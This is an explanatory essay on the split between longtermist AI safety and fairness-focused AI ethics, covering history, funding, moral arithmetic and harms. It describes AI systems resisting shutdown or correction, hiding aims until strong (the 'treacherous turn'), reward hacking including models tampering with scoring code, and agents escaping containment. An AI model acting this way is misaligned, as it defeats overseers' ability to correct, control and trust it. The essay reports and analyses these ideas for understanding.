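# Longtermist and fairness-focused views of AI risk: a disagreement about what the problem is

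## Who the two schools are and how they formed

Researchers who study the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) fall roughly into two schools, which disagree about which dangers deserve attention first. The longtermist school judges AI mainly by its effect on humanity's survival and long-run future. Its members typically ask whether engineers could still correct or switch off a system that plans better than they do. The fairness-focused school judges AI mainly by how its harms, its benefits and control over it are divided among people alive now. Its members would ask what happens to a job applicant whom screening software wrongly rejects, who profits from the software, and who is responsible for the mistake. Many writers call the longtermist school "AI safety" and the fairness-focused school "AI ethics".

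An outsider could easily take "AI ethics" and "AI safety" for two names for the same thing. Scott Aaronson, a quantum-computing theorist, did so until 2022, when he took a year's leave from his university to work on safety at OpenAI. That November he told an audience in Austin that the two communities "despise each other". In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, the mathematician Häggström (2024) repeats the remark and finds it exaggerated, though less so than he would like.

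### The vocabulary

Longtermism is the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. Its best-known books are Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) and William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022). Both authors are philosophers who helped start effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Such a loss could occur even if people survived, for example under a tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. Some critics distrust the whole concept. Émile P. Torres, a philosopher who spent ten years in the movement before turning against it, told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that the movement's writers count any descendants we might have as "humanity". By that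 definition, Homo sapiens could disappear within a decade without human extinction having occurred.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what it is meant to pursue. The usual illustration is Nick Bostrom's imaginary machine, which has the harmless goal of making paperclips and turns every available resource into them, including the resources that keep people alive. Part of the dispute is who decides what a system is meant to pursue. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) object that the word "alignment" suggests two well-defined things that only need to be lined up. But people's stated preferences can differ from their interests, one person's preferences can clash with another's, and disadvantaged people may have learned to expect less than would be good for them.

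Algorithmic bias is a system's tendency to treat some groups of people worse than others without good reason. Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, who studies the AI safety community, gives a common example in *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink. An employer screens job candidates with software trained mostly on the CVs of white men from elite universities, and candidates who don't fit that description may lose out. Another of her examples is a face recognition system that picks out the wrong person and leads the police to a wrongful arrest.

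A sociotechnical approach studies an AI system together with the people, institutions and rules around it. A purely technical study of the hiring software might stop at the error rate, while a sociotechnical one would also examine why the employer bought the tool, what recruiters do with its scores and whether a rejected candidate can appeal. In *Measuring the Machine*, Johnson (2026) applies the approach beyond hiring, to the evaluation of generative AI, arguing that models, people and institutions shape one another's values.

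### Two beginnings

Worry about machines escaping human control is older than either school. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* cites a 1960 essay by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned that as machines grew more capable, their catastrophic dominance came closer. The research programme began much later. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, founded the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) around 2000, and Bostrom, then at Oxford, published the paperclip example in 2003. Most academics ignored both men for years.

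Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) changed that. The book argued that a machine far more intelligent than people could be impossible to control and might destroy them without any malice. It found readers well outside philosophy, including Elon Musk. AI researchers met to discuss the subject at a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015. In 2016, machine-learning researchers published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which turned a philosophical worry into five problems engineers could work on, ranging from unwanted side effects to the supervision of systems whose work people cannot easily check. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) treats that paper as the point where the field acquired a technical agenda. In August 2016, the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. In January 2017, another conference,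 at Asilomar in California, produced principles that several thousand AI researchers signed.

The fairness-focused school formed in the same years, from tests of products already on the market. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica investigated COMPAS, software that American courts used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend. It reported that the software wrongly marked black defendants as high-risk at nearly twice the rate of white ones. The vendor disputed the analysis, and researchers have argued ever since about what a fair score would be. In "Gender Shades" (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial systems that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. The error rate was at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men and as high as 34.7% for darker-skinned women.

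Buolamwini and Gebru presented that work in February 2018 at the first meeting of what is now the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT). The first AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) took place the same month, so the fairness-focused school had regular places to publish almost from the start.

The two histories look more separate now than they did to some people at the time. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) lists Russell's centre alongside the AI Now Institute, which was founded in November 2017 to study AI's social effects. It presents both as products of one long effort by AI researchers to make their technology safe and beneficial.

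### The quarrel of 2023

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and made AI risk front-page news. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risk, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. More than 30,000 people signed it.

The letter cited a 2021 paper known as "Stochastic Parrots" as part of its evidence that AI could pose profound risks. In that paper, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell had argued that large language models reproduce the prejudices of their training text and cause environmental and social harm. In a public reply to the letter, they agreed with some of its proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but objected that it dwelt on imagined powerful minds and passed over harms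 already under way: the exploitation of workers, the taking of data and the concentration of power in a few companies. They wrote that these harms result from what people and corporations do with automated systems, and that regulators should focus on transparency and accountability.

Two months later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that the world should give the risk of extinction from AI the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Critics objected to the company signatures. Gebru objected that people who had put billions of dollars into the companies building AI were talking about it as an agent with a will of its own. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the center,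 answered that bias and misinformation were also important and urgent, and that societies can manage several risks at once.

By the summer of 2023 the schools were quarreling in public, one through signed documents and the other through a written rebuttal. The FAccT conference also entered the policy debate, and its website lists a "Statement on AI Harms and Policy" among that year's business. The hostility is older than the letters, though. Bristow and colleagues describe tensions that had existed for years and became more visible once newspapers took an interest.

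### How the longtermist side was built

The longtermist side still had no conference of its own in 2021. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) describes a young research community that met in workshops at the big machine-learning conferences and drew support from philanthropies concerned with existential risk. The community has since built its own institutions. *Math for AI safety* (2026), which invites mathematicians to join the field, lists seven research organisations, two programmes that pair newcomers with mentors (MATS and SPAR), a mathematical conference (ILIAD) and a series of Alignment Workshops. The four funders it lists include the philanthropy Coefficient Giving and a government body, the UK's AI Security Institute, so the field's funding no longer comes only from private donors.

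They still carry much of it. Coefficient Giving, known until recently as Open Philanthropy, has close ties to effective altruism. It has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on what it calls transformative AI, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. The same article reports that much of the research first appears as preprints or as posts on LessWrong, a web forum, and its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. To join the Alignment Forum, even people who work on alignment professionally have to earn the trust of existing members, for instance by posting good work on LessWrong.

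Safety researchers give several reasons for avoiding the usual academic venues. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the safety non-profit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a very long time at the frontier of AI. Peer review in computer science has also deteriorated, to the point that overworked reviewers hand papers to ChatGPT. David Krueger, an AI professor at Montreal, collected less flattering explanations from safety researchers outside universities. They said that the people they wanted to reach already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, and that nobody wanted to write them.

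*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* is the fullest outside study of the AI safety community. Ahmed and four colleagues from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy published it in the journal *First Monday* in 2024. They began the study in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was giving large sums to longtermist causes through his FTX Future Fund. Ahmed wanted to know how that much money would affect a group that was already close-knit and well placed. The fund collapsed with his company that year, but the community kept growing.

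Ahmed and her colleagues examined four places where the community recruits people and produces knowledge: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research papers, and prize competitions. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) had already noted that safety research often included attempts to forecast AI capabilities. Ahmed's team concludes that effective altruists, longtermists and students of existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and methods for deciding what is true. The activities reinforce one another. For example, a student might read *Superintelligence* in a campus group, find the forums, get career advice, take a job at an AI company and keep reading safety research on the same forums. Members carry the community's ideas into the companies, universities and policy organisations they join.

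Describing who joins, Ahmed said on *Overthink* that her team kept meeting people trained in computer science, engineering, statistics, mathematics and physics, and some philosophers. She told Hendrix that people were reluctant to disclose connections, and that her colleagues had seen forum posts suggesting that people not mention, or play down, a project's link to effective altruism.

The study behind this picture is interpretive, and its abstract and introduction report no measurement of how widespread the habits are. Ahmed is not neutral, since she regards much of the field's concern as speculative. The paper also came out in a special issue whose contributors reviewed one another's work. The editors, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, told Hendrix that they chose a supportive process because earlier reviewers elsewhere had discouraged authors from naming power as a problem. That may well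 be true, but critics also fault LessWrong for friendly review by like-minded colleagues.

The central finding nonetheless has support from Transformer, which has little motive to invent it, since it names Coefficient Giving as its own main funder. Transformer also describes a field in which funders, researchers and company staff share offices, friends and partners, mostly in London and the San Francisco Bay Area. As an example of the harm this does, it reports complaints from natural language processing researchers that newcomers from AI safety rediscover existing methods. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), itself a work of safety research, draws on Ahmed's study to describe a community that relies on trust and reputation, and proposes open documentation that outsiders can check as a remedy. Close ties are to be expected in a small field that worked almost alone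 for a decade, but they become a problem when the same few people decide what to study, fund it and judge the results.

### How the fairness-focused side was built

The fairness-focused school has a more conventional academic home. FAccT belongs to the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society for computer scientists, and publishes peer-reviewed proceedings. Bristow and colleagues trace the school's ideas to work on algorithmic bias, machine ethics, critical theory and the social study of science and technology, so it has far more contact with the social sciences than the longtermist school.

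Even so, technical work has dominated. Laufer, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Four Years of FAccT*, collected all 224 papers from the conference's first four years, sorted them by topic by hand and with statistical methods, and mapped who cited whom. They found an outsized share of machine learning and quantitative work on fairness, at the expense of AI policy and governance. They also wrote to 918 authors, reviewers and organisers, of whom 60 replied. Three quarters of the respondents had a scientific or technical background and 39% came from the humanities, social sciences or arts (some ticked both). Of the 54 who described their politics, two thirds chose "liberal" and none chose "conservative" or "libertarian". Laufer and colleagues, who are FAccT insiders themselves, report the same leaning in their own team. With a response rate of 6.5%, the survey is weak evidence about the conference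 as a whole, but it does suggest that the longtermist school, often criticised as homogeneous, may not be alone in this.

Some of the sharpest criticism of the conference has come from people who want it to be more radical. In *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics*, Birhane, Ruane and colleagues (2022) examined how the FAccT and AIES literature handled lasting inequalities of power. They concluded that the field needed to pay more attention to concrete uses and to the experience of the people affected.

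Respondents to the FAccT survey also worried about ties to industry, which are easy to find. Microsoft (2022) announced that it was sponsoring that year's conference and had 17 accepted papers and a keynote there; its page also names nine members of the steering committee. Young, Katell and Krafft (2022), in *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, argued that individual disclosure of funding was too weak a safeguard. They asked the conference to set an example in managing conflicts of interest, make room for activists who could speak directly about algorithmic harm, and encourage open dissent where they saw a manufactured consensus. By 2023 the conference website had a sponsorship policy and a page disclosing funding sources, which was more than Ahmed found among longtermists but less than Young and colleagues wanted.

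The best-known figures on corporate funding cover computer science as a whole. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020), whose title compares large technology companies with the tobacco industry, searched for financial ties between those technology companies and computer science professors. It found ties for 125 professors and none for 23, and could not determine the status of the other 119. Of the 148 whose status was known, 84% had received money or employment from these companies at some point, though the unknown cases could change that figure considerably. The study suggests that such ties explain why so much fairness research looks for technical fixes to social problems. This is plausible, but a count of ties cannot establish it, because computer scientists might favour technical fixes whoever paid them.

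Both schools are accused of letting their funders shape their work. Fairness researchers say that a few wealthy donors have bought the longtermists' agenda, and some of them say that technology companies have softened their own field's agenda. The evidence clearly shows that both schools depend on this money, but not that it changed any particular researcher's conclusions.

### Why the labels mislead

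People have long described the split as one between "near-term" and "long-term" concerns. Häggström thinks these terms should be dropped. In 2020 the most ambitious forecast of transformative AI, by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, had a median about three decades away. By 2024 many estimates had shrunk to less than ten years, and "long-term" is an odd name for something expected this decade. "Near-term" is no better for bias and discrimination, which will be around for the foreseeable future. Bristow and colleagues add that the terms are loaded, since "near-term" hints at short-sightedness and "long-term" at vision.

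"Ethics" doesn't distinguish the two schools, because longtermism is also a position in moral philosophy. A duty to future generations is as much an ethical claim as a duty to treat job applicants equally. "Safety" is too narrow when people reserve it for extinction, since someone whom the police arrest after a false face recognition match has good reason to see that as a safety problem. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, examine a definition that counts any project aiming to prevent or reduce harm from AI as AI safety. That definition would include "Gender Shades". The word divides people because this definition, as they admit, conflicts with how safety researchers and organisations talk.

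More seriously, many people fit neither description, or both. Häggström has taught AI ethics while doing research in AI safety. Torres has belonged to each camp in turn. Accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster, belong to neither. Bristow and colleagues list questions that cut across the supposed divide, including whether intelligence can be quantified, whether the concentration of power in AI companies is undemocratic, and whether freely downloadable models will become a serious danger. A person's answer to one of these questions is a poor guide to their answers to the others.

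"Longtermist" and "fairness-focused" are imperfect labels too. A researcher who expects a catastrophe within ten years may want to prevent it purely for the sake of people already alive, without holding any view about the distant future. On the other side, Burrell told Hendrix that fairness was too narrow to cover what worried her. An automated decision can give everyone an equal share and still take away people's say over their own lives.

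## The longtermist view: could AI end or permanently worsen humanity's future?

The longtermist case about AI combines a moral claim with a technical one. The moral claim is that losing humanity's whole future would be so much worse than any other disaster that even slightly reducing the chance of it matters a great deal. The technical claim is that AI developers could cause such a loss by accident, by building a system that pursues the wrong goal and that nobody can stop. Someone can accept the technical claim and reject the moral one, and many people warning about AI in 2026 never mention future generations.

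### Counting future lives

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace with two nuclear wars, one that kills 99% of the world's people and one that kills everybody. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he believed most people would disagree. Survivors of the first war could rebuild, and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years.

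*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many potential lives are lost by delaying space settlement. The Virgo Supercluster, the cluster of galaxies that includes our own, has about ten trillion stars. If each could support ten billion people, every second of delay in settling them would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. Bostrom argued that reducing the risk of never settling the stars matters far more than developing technology quickly, because galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause would last years or decades. By his estimate, cutting that risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years.

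The argument doesn't need space travel. Ten years later Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, assumed only that a billion people could live on Earth for a billion years, which makes 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. The value of a precaution is then a simple product:

value = reduction in the probability of catastrophe × number of lives at stake

If 10¹⁶ lives are at stake, a precaution that lowers the probability of existential catastrophe by one millionth of one percentage point, or one in 100 million, is worth as much as saving 100 million people. Bostrom suggested a rule of thumb called "maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an OK outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He added that it is not an absolute principle, since there are other moral ends.

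Extinction is one of four kinds of existential catastrophe on his list. In the other three, humanity could survive but stagnate forever, reach full technological power in a hopelessly flawed form, or reach it in good shape and later ruin its prospects. An AI that kept people alive under permanent control would be an example of the flawed form.

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) turned the argument into a comparison between ways of spending money. They use "strong longtermism" to mean the view that effects on the far future are the most important feature of what we do today. Their benchmark is handing out malaria bednets, one of the best ways known to help people now, which saves a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. To beat it, spending on the far future has to save more lives per $100 on average.

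Greaves and MacAskill consider an objection they call the washing-out hypothesis. The effects of most actions become harder to predict with time, so their expected benefits might fade away within decades. They reply that some states of the world, once entered, last extremely long. Extinction is one, and a world ruled by a superintelligent AI could be another, because the AI could copy itself, would never age and could watch everything. If we can change the odds of entering such a state, the effect won't wash out.

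Their estimate for AI has three steps. They assume a 0.1% probability of an existential catastrophe from superintelligence over the coming century, below the 1–10% that experts tended to give in surveys. They then guess that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would remove at least 1% of that risk, or 0.001 percentage points. They multiply this reduction by the expected number of future lives, using a main estimate of 10²⁴, a low one of 10¹⁸ and a restricted one of 10¹⁴, which excludes space settlement and conscious machines. Here is the expected number of lives that $100 would save on each estimate.

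| Use of $100 | Main (10²⁴) | Low (10¹⁸) | Restricted (10¹⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preventing pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Reducing risks from AI | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

The AI figure in the last column can be checked with simple arithmetic. A reduction of 0.001 percentage points is one part in 100,000. A billion dollars is ten million times $100, so each $100 lowers the risk by one part in a trillion, and a trillionth of 10¹⁴ lives is 100.

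On the restricted estimate, the asteroid and pandemic programmes do less good per dollar than bednets, while AI safety work does 4,000 times as much. The most cautious version of the argument therefore depends on the AI figure, whose inputs are the least certain of the three. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that there is no hard quantitative evidence on how much AI safety work achieves per dollar. AI safety work would still beat bednets unless the figure were more than 4,000 times too high.

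The count of future lives is also open to challenge. In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad argues that estimates like Bostrom's are inflated, partly because they neglect cumulative risk. To last a billion years, humanity must survive ten million centuries in a row. If the risk stayed at 20% a century, humanity could expect to last only about five more centuries, which at ten billion lives a century is about 50 billion people. The astronomical estimates therefore depend on the risk being serious now but almost disappearing later.

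Longtermists can answer that the expected number of future people stays large even when a long, safe future is doubtful. Someone who gives that future a probability of only 1% still has to count 1% of an enormous population. The arithmetic is right, but it makes the conclusion depend on a scenario that person considers very unlikely. Greaves and MacAskill accept that their treatment of tiny probabilities is controversial and may be essential to the argument. Whether to add up possible people in this way at all is a separate, moral dispute.

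### The argument from people alive now

If AI could kill everyone within a few decades, ordinary concern for people alive today is reason enough to prevent it. In 2003, Bostrom estimated what extinction would mean if only existing people counted and none of them would live to enjoy the settlement of space. Each of the six billion people then alive would lose about 40 years of life. He placed that loss in the same range as those from poverty, hunger and disease. On this view, preventing extinction would be very important, but it would no longer override everything else.

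Shulman and Thornley, who are sympathetic to longtermism, give the fullest version of the argument in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, a chapter in *Essays on longtermism* (2025). They object that the longtermist argument proves too much, because a government that took it literally would impose extreme costs on its citizens for minuscule reductions in risk, and would lose their support. They instead use the cost-benefit analysis that American agencies already apply to road safety and pollution.

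Shulman and Thornley start from Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: a 10% risk of existential catastrophe from AI, a 3% risk of one from engineered pandemics, and a 5% risk of full-scale nuclear war. Together these imply that each American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a disaster within a decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. Shulman and Thornley propose a package of precautions that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They think it would cut the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million a life, the lowest value the Department of Transportation uses, and with a steep discount for the delay, the benefit is $646 billion. About 80% of it would go to Americans alive today.

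Most of the package concerns pandemics. AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion, and the chapter doesn't calculate their benefit separately. Its figures imply that the $10 billion would pay for itself if it had about a 1 in 65,000 chance of averting a global catastrophe, and even a sceptic about AI risk might grant that it does.

But passing a government's test is much easier than beating the best charities. The package costs about $80,000 per life saved, counting lives in all countries, which is twenty times as much as bednets. For AI alone, if we apply Greaves and MacAskill's estimates only to the eight billion people now living, their $1 billion saves 80,000 lives at $12,500 each, so bednets are still about three times cheaper. If the probability of catastrophe is 1% instead of 0.1%, the cost falls to $1,250 per life, which is less than bednets. A donor who cares only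 about living people should therefore switch from malaria to AI at a probability of roughly 0.3%, provided that the catastrophe would come in their lifetimes and that the money works as well as Greaves and MacAskill guessed.

That second condition is a worry because they wrote when the only major foundation focused on the problem spent less than $30 million a year on it, and the easiest work may since have been done. In a forum debate, *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, one participant cites analyses in which AI safety saves present lives more cheaply than the charities GiveWell recommends. Another doubts that there are easy gains, and isn't sure that past efforts, apart from building up the field, have done more good than harm.

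The best-known warnings of 2025 and 2026 are about danger to people alive today, so readers can find them alarming without holding any view about the distant future. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a worldwide ban on advanced AI. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". Ghaffary (2026) reports in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* that his posts drew more than 100 million views. She also quotes Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had just joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit, on a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

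Concern for the living can also point the other way. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure ageing. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and would have 1,400 if everyone's risk of death stayed as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. If launching the system kills everyone with probability *x*, it still raises life expectancy as long as

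(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any *x* below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the cure for ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the same formula would put the limit at about 33%. When Bostrom lets safety improve with time, his models often recommend waiting, but usually for less than ten years.

This is less of a reversal than it seems, since the 2003 paper already noted that someone who counts only existing people should care more about speed. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reply defending the paper says that counting only existing people isn't necessarily the right stance, all things considered, but only one component of a more plausible view. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* still appalled Häggström, who had long counted Bostrom among his main influences. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that the calculation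 leaves out future generations, which he cares about, and doubts that ordinary people would accept a large risk of extinction for the chance of a thousand-year life. At a minimum, he wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent first.

So the moral premise matters to policy even among people who agree about the danger. Both arguments support spending on safety, but they can differ on how long to wait, because a delay that protects future generations also leads to the deaths of some people who are already old.

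### Why a mistake might be permanent

The technical argument begins with how developers train AI systems. They choose a reward function, which scores the system's behaviour, and an algorithm adjusts the system to raise its score. The reward function is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the developers want, and a good one is hard to find. Shulman and Thornley mention a program that learned to pause Tetris forever so that it could never lose.

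A system can also learn the wrong goal from a reward that seemed right. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to play a video game in which it had to reach a coin at the right-hand end of the stage. When they moved the coin, the model still ran skilfully to the right, because it had learned to go right, which had always earned the reward before. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, and it worries them because the model stayed competent while pursuing a goal nobody had intended.

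A much more intelligent system would probably realise what its makers meant, but it wouldn't necessarily want the same thing. Häggström sets out the standard argument in two parts, which he credits to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and to Bostrom. The first is the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any final goal is compatible with any level of intelligence. Critics have replied that a sufficiently intelligent machine would see that killing people to make paperclips is wrong. Häggström thinks they confuse facts with values, since a machine could know everything about human morality without being motivated by it.

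The second part is instrumental convergence, the claim that very different final goals give a system reasons to pursue the same intermediate goals. Suppose a system's only goal is to prove theorems. It will prove more of them with more computers, so it has a reason to acquire them. It will prove none after someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. It would prove fewer if its owners retrained it to write poetry, so it has a reason to resist correction. Almost any other open-ended goal would give the system the same reasons, even if it had no malice or survival instinct.

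A system that expected its developers to correct it would also have a reason to hide its aims. It could behave well in training and wait until it was strong enough to resist them, which Bostrom calls the treacherous turn. Engineers usually make technology safe by testing a product, watching it fail and repairing it. The treacherous turn would undermine this method because the system would pass its tests until repair was impossible. A system that had secured its own position might then keep it for as long as civilisation lasted. This possibility connects the technical argument with Greaves and MacAskill's lasting states of the world.

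Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, takes AI risk seriously but is "somewhat skeptical of this overly theoretical mode of thinking". In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) he writes that people who don't build AI systems every day underestimate how often neat stories about them turn out wrong. Häggström replies that if laboratory experience gives grounds for optimism, Amodei owes the public the reasoning.

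Instrumental convergence describes what would be useful to an agent with a stable goal and the ability to plan far ahead. It can't show that training will produce such an agent, and Häggström himself says the framework isn't a mathematical theorem. But the argument requires only a fair chance that training will produce one, and companies are working hard on systems that carry out long tasks independently. In 2026 some of OpenAI's agents escaped their containment and broke into another company's website, though people disagree about how much evidence this provides about a takeover.

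### Turning the worry into a research problem

Technical researchers in this school prefer a problem with an agent, an intended objective, and a measurable gap between the two, because an engineer cannot start work on "make AI good for humanity." They also want a solution that keeps working as the agent becomes more capable, because a method that fails only on very powerful systems would fail when nobody could repair the damage.

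"Concrete Problems in AI Safety", the 2016 paper that gave the field its technical agenda, showed what this looks like in practice. Amodei and Christiano were among its authors. They imagined an office cleaning robot and described five ways it could go wrong:

- **Side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because going through it is quicker than going round.
- **Reward hacking.** Rewarded for seeing no mess, it covers the mess up or switches off its camera.
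- **Scalable oversight.** Its owner can't check every decision, so it has to learn from occasional feedback which objects are rubbish and which are somebody's phone.
- **Safe exploration.** It should try out new ways of mopping, but never put a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- **Distributional shift.** Habits it learned in an office could be dangerous in a factory.

The first two come from a wrong objective. In the third, the objective is right but impractical to check often. The last two concern what happens while the system is learning or after its surroundings change.

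Their later histories differ a great deal. To limit side effects, researchers designed penalties for changing the surroundings more than a task requires. They tested these mostly in small simulated worlds, and the penalties never became a standard part of training chatbots. Safe exploration lost some prominence when the field turned to language models, which learn mainly from existing text, so their training carries little risk of physical accidents. It matters again now that companies train agents to act on computers.

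Research on oversight had the greatest practical success. In 2017 Christiano, Amodei and colleagues trained simulated robots by asking people which of two short video clips showed better behaviour. A second model learned to predict the answers and supplied the reward, so people didn't have to judge every action. A version of this method later helped turn language models into usable chatbots. But the method also created a new proxy, human approval. One simulated robot hand learned to fool the people judging the clips by hovering between the camera and an object, so that it only seemed to be grasping it. This problem gets worse when a system writes proofs or software that its judges can't fully follow.

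Researchers came to divide distributional shift into two problems. A system in new surroundings may become incompetent, which users tend to notice. Or it may stay competent but pursue the wrong goal, like the model that ran past the coin. Safety researchers now give much of their attention to the second problem.

Reward hacking remains a problem in the most advanced systems. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that models given programming tasks sometimes tampered with the code that scored them. Ten years after the cleaning robot example was published, none of the five problems has a solution that researchers expect to work for systems much more capable than people.

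### When is a proxy hackable?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the second problem an exact form. A policy is a rule that determines what a system does in each situation. Write *J*(*π*) for the true reward that a policy *π* earns on average, and *P*(*π*) for its average proxy reward. The proxy is hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies *π* and *π′* such that

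*P*(*π′*) > *P*(*π*) and *J*(*π′*) < *J*(*π*)

A proxy is hackable if the system can switch to a policy that scores better on the proxy but is actually worse, and unhackable if no such switch is possible.

Suppose a cleaning robot has a true reward and a proxy reward, which is based on how clean the floor looks to a camera. The robot can do nothing, which earns 0 on both, or clean the floor, which earns 8 on both. With only these two policies, the proxy is unhackable. If the robot then learns to hide the dirt under a rug, the floor looks spotless and the proxy reward is 10, but the dirt damages the floor and the true reward is −1. Switching from cleaning to hiding the dirt raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one, so the proxy has become hackable even though nobody changed it. Because new abilities can make a proxy hackable in this way, this school distrusts a safety test passed by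 a weaker system.

A proxy can fail even if it ranks the options correctly. Suppose the robot can do nothing (0 on both the proxy and the true reward), wipe quickly (8 on the proxy, 4 on the true reward) or clean thoroughly (10 on both). Both measures rank these options in the same order. But if the robot tosses a coin each day to choose between doing nothing and cleaning thoroughly, it averages 5 on both. Switching from the coin toss to the quick wipe raises the proxy from 5 to 8 but lowers the true reward from 5 to 4.

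Skalse and colleagues proved that when a system can choose any policy, including random mixtures, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. Useful unhackable proxies do exist when the set of policies is limited.

The theorem shows that nobody can choose a merely approximate proxy and be sure that pushing it higher will never make things worse. It does not show that every such proxy will cause serious harm in practice. One bad pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, however small the loss and however unlikely the system is to find that pair in training. Many hackable proxies, such as school exams, work well enough in daily life.

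### What the framing leaves out

The definition takes the true reward as given. *J* is a single function, and the mathematics is the same no matter whose wishes it represents. The office robot has the same technical problem whether *J* represents the wishes of the company, the cleaners the robot replaces or the people who work there. The problem does not include who owns the robot, who bears the consequences of its mistakes or whether anyone should have built it.

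Researchers leave these questions out deliberately. They need a fixed target before they can measure a gap, and a method for closing the gap would be useful whichever target society chose. They work on the gap first because winning the argument about which goal a very capable system should have achieves little if nobody can make it pursue any intended goal. An unfair decision about a controllable system does harm, sometimes terrible harm, but people can still fight to reverse it, which they couldn't do after a loss of control.

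Greaves and MacAskill describe both technical research to make superintelligent systems do "what we intend" and policy work to encourage cooperation between countries and companies. Shulman and Thornley want governments to fund both. Because the labour is divided, someone who works on reward functions may think that questions of power are just as important but that other people are better at them.

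Besides an AI takeover, Greaves and MacAskill fear that an authoritarian leader could obtain superintelligence first, crush all opposition with an AI police force and army, and finally hand power to a successor system built to share his goals. In that scenario, the engineers have solved their problem, because the system pursues its intended objective however capable it becomes. The outcome is still an existential catastrophe by the longtermists' own definition, so even they need to say whose intentions count.

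## The fairness-focused view: whom does AI harm, and who answers for it?

The fairness-focused school starts with the questions that safety engineers set aside: who owns a system, who chose to use it and who is harmed when it makes a mistake. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) opens with some of the people harmed. Michigan's MIDAS software wrongly flagged Brian Russell for unemployment fraud, one of more than 20,000 such cases. Russell, who had two young children to support, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. RealPage, a tenant-screening tool, attached a false arrest record to Davone Jackson's name. He lost his place in low-income housing and spent nearly a year in a motel room with his nine-year-old daughter. Police arrested Robert Williams because face recognition software had matched him to the wrong person.

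None of this software was especially intelligent. It did damage because an institution acted on its output and the person affected had no quick way to object. So people in this school ask whom a system has harmed, who gained from it, who decided to use it, whether it works, and whether anyone should have built it.

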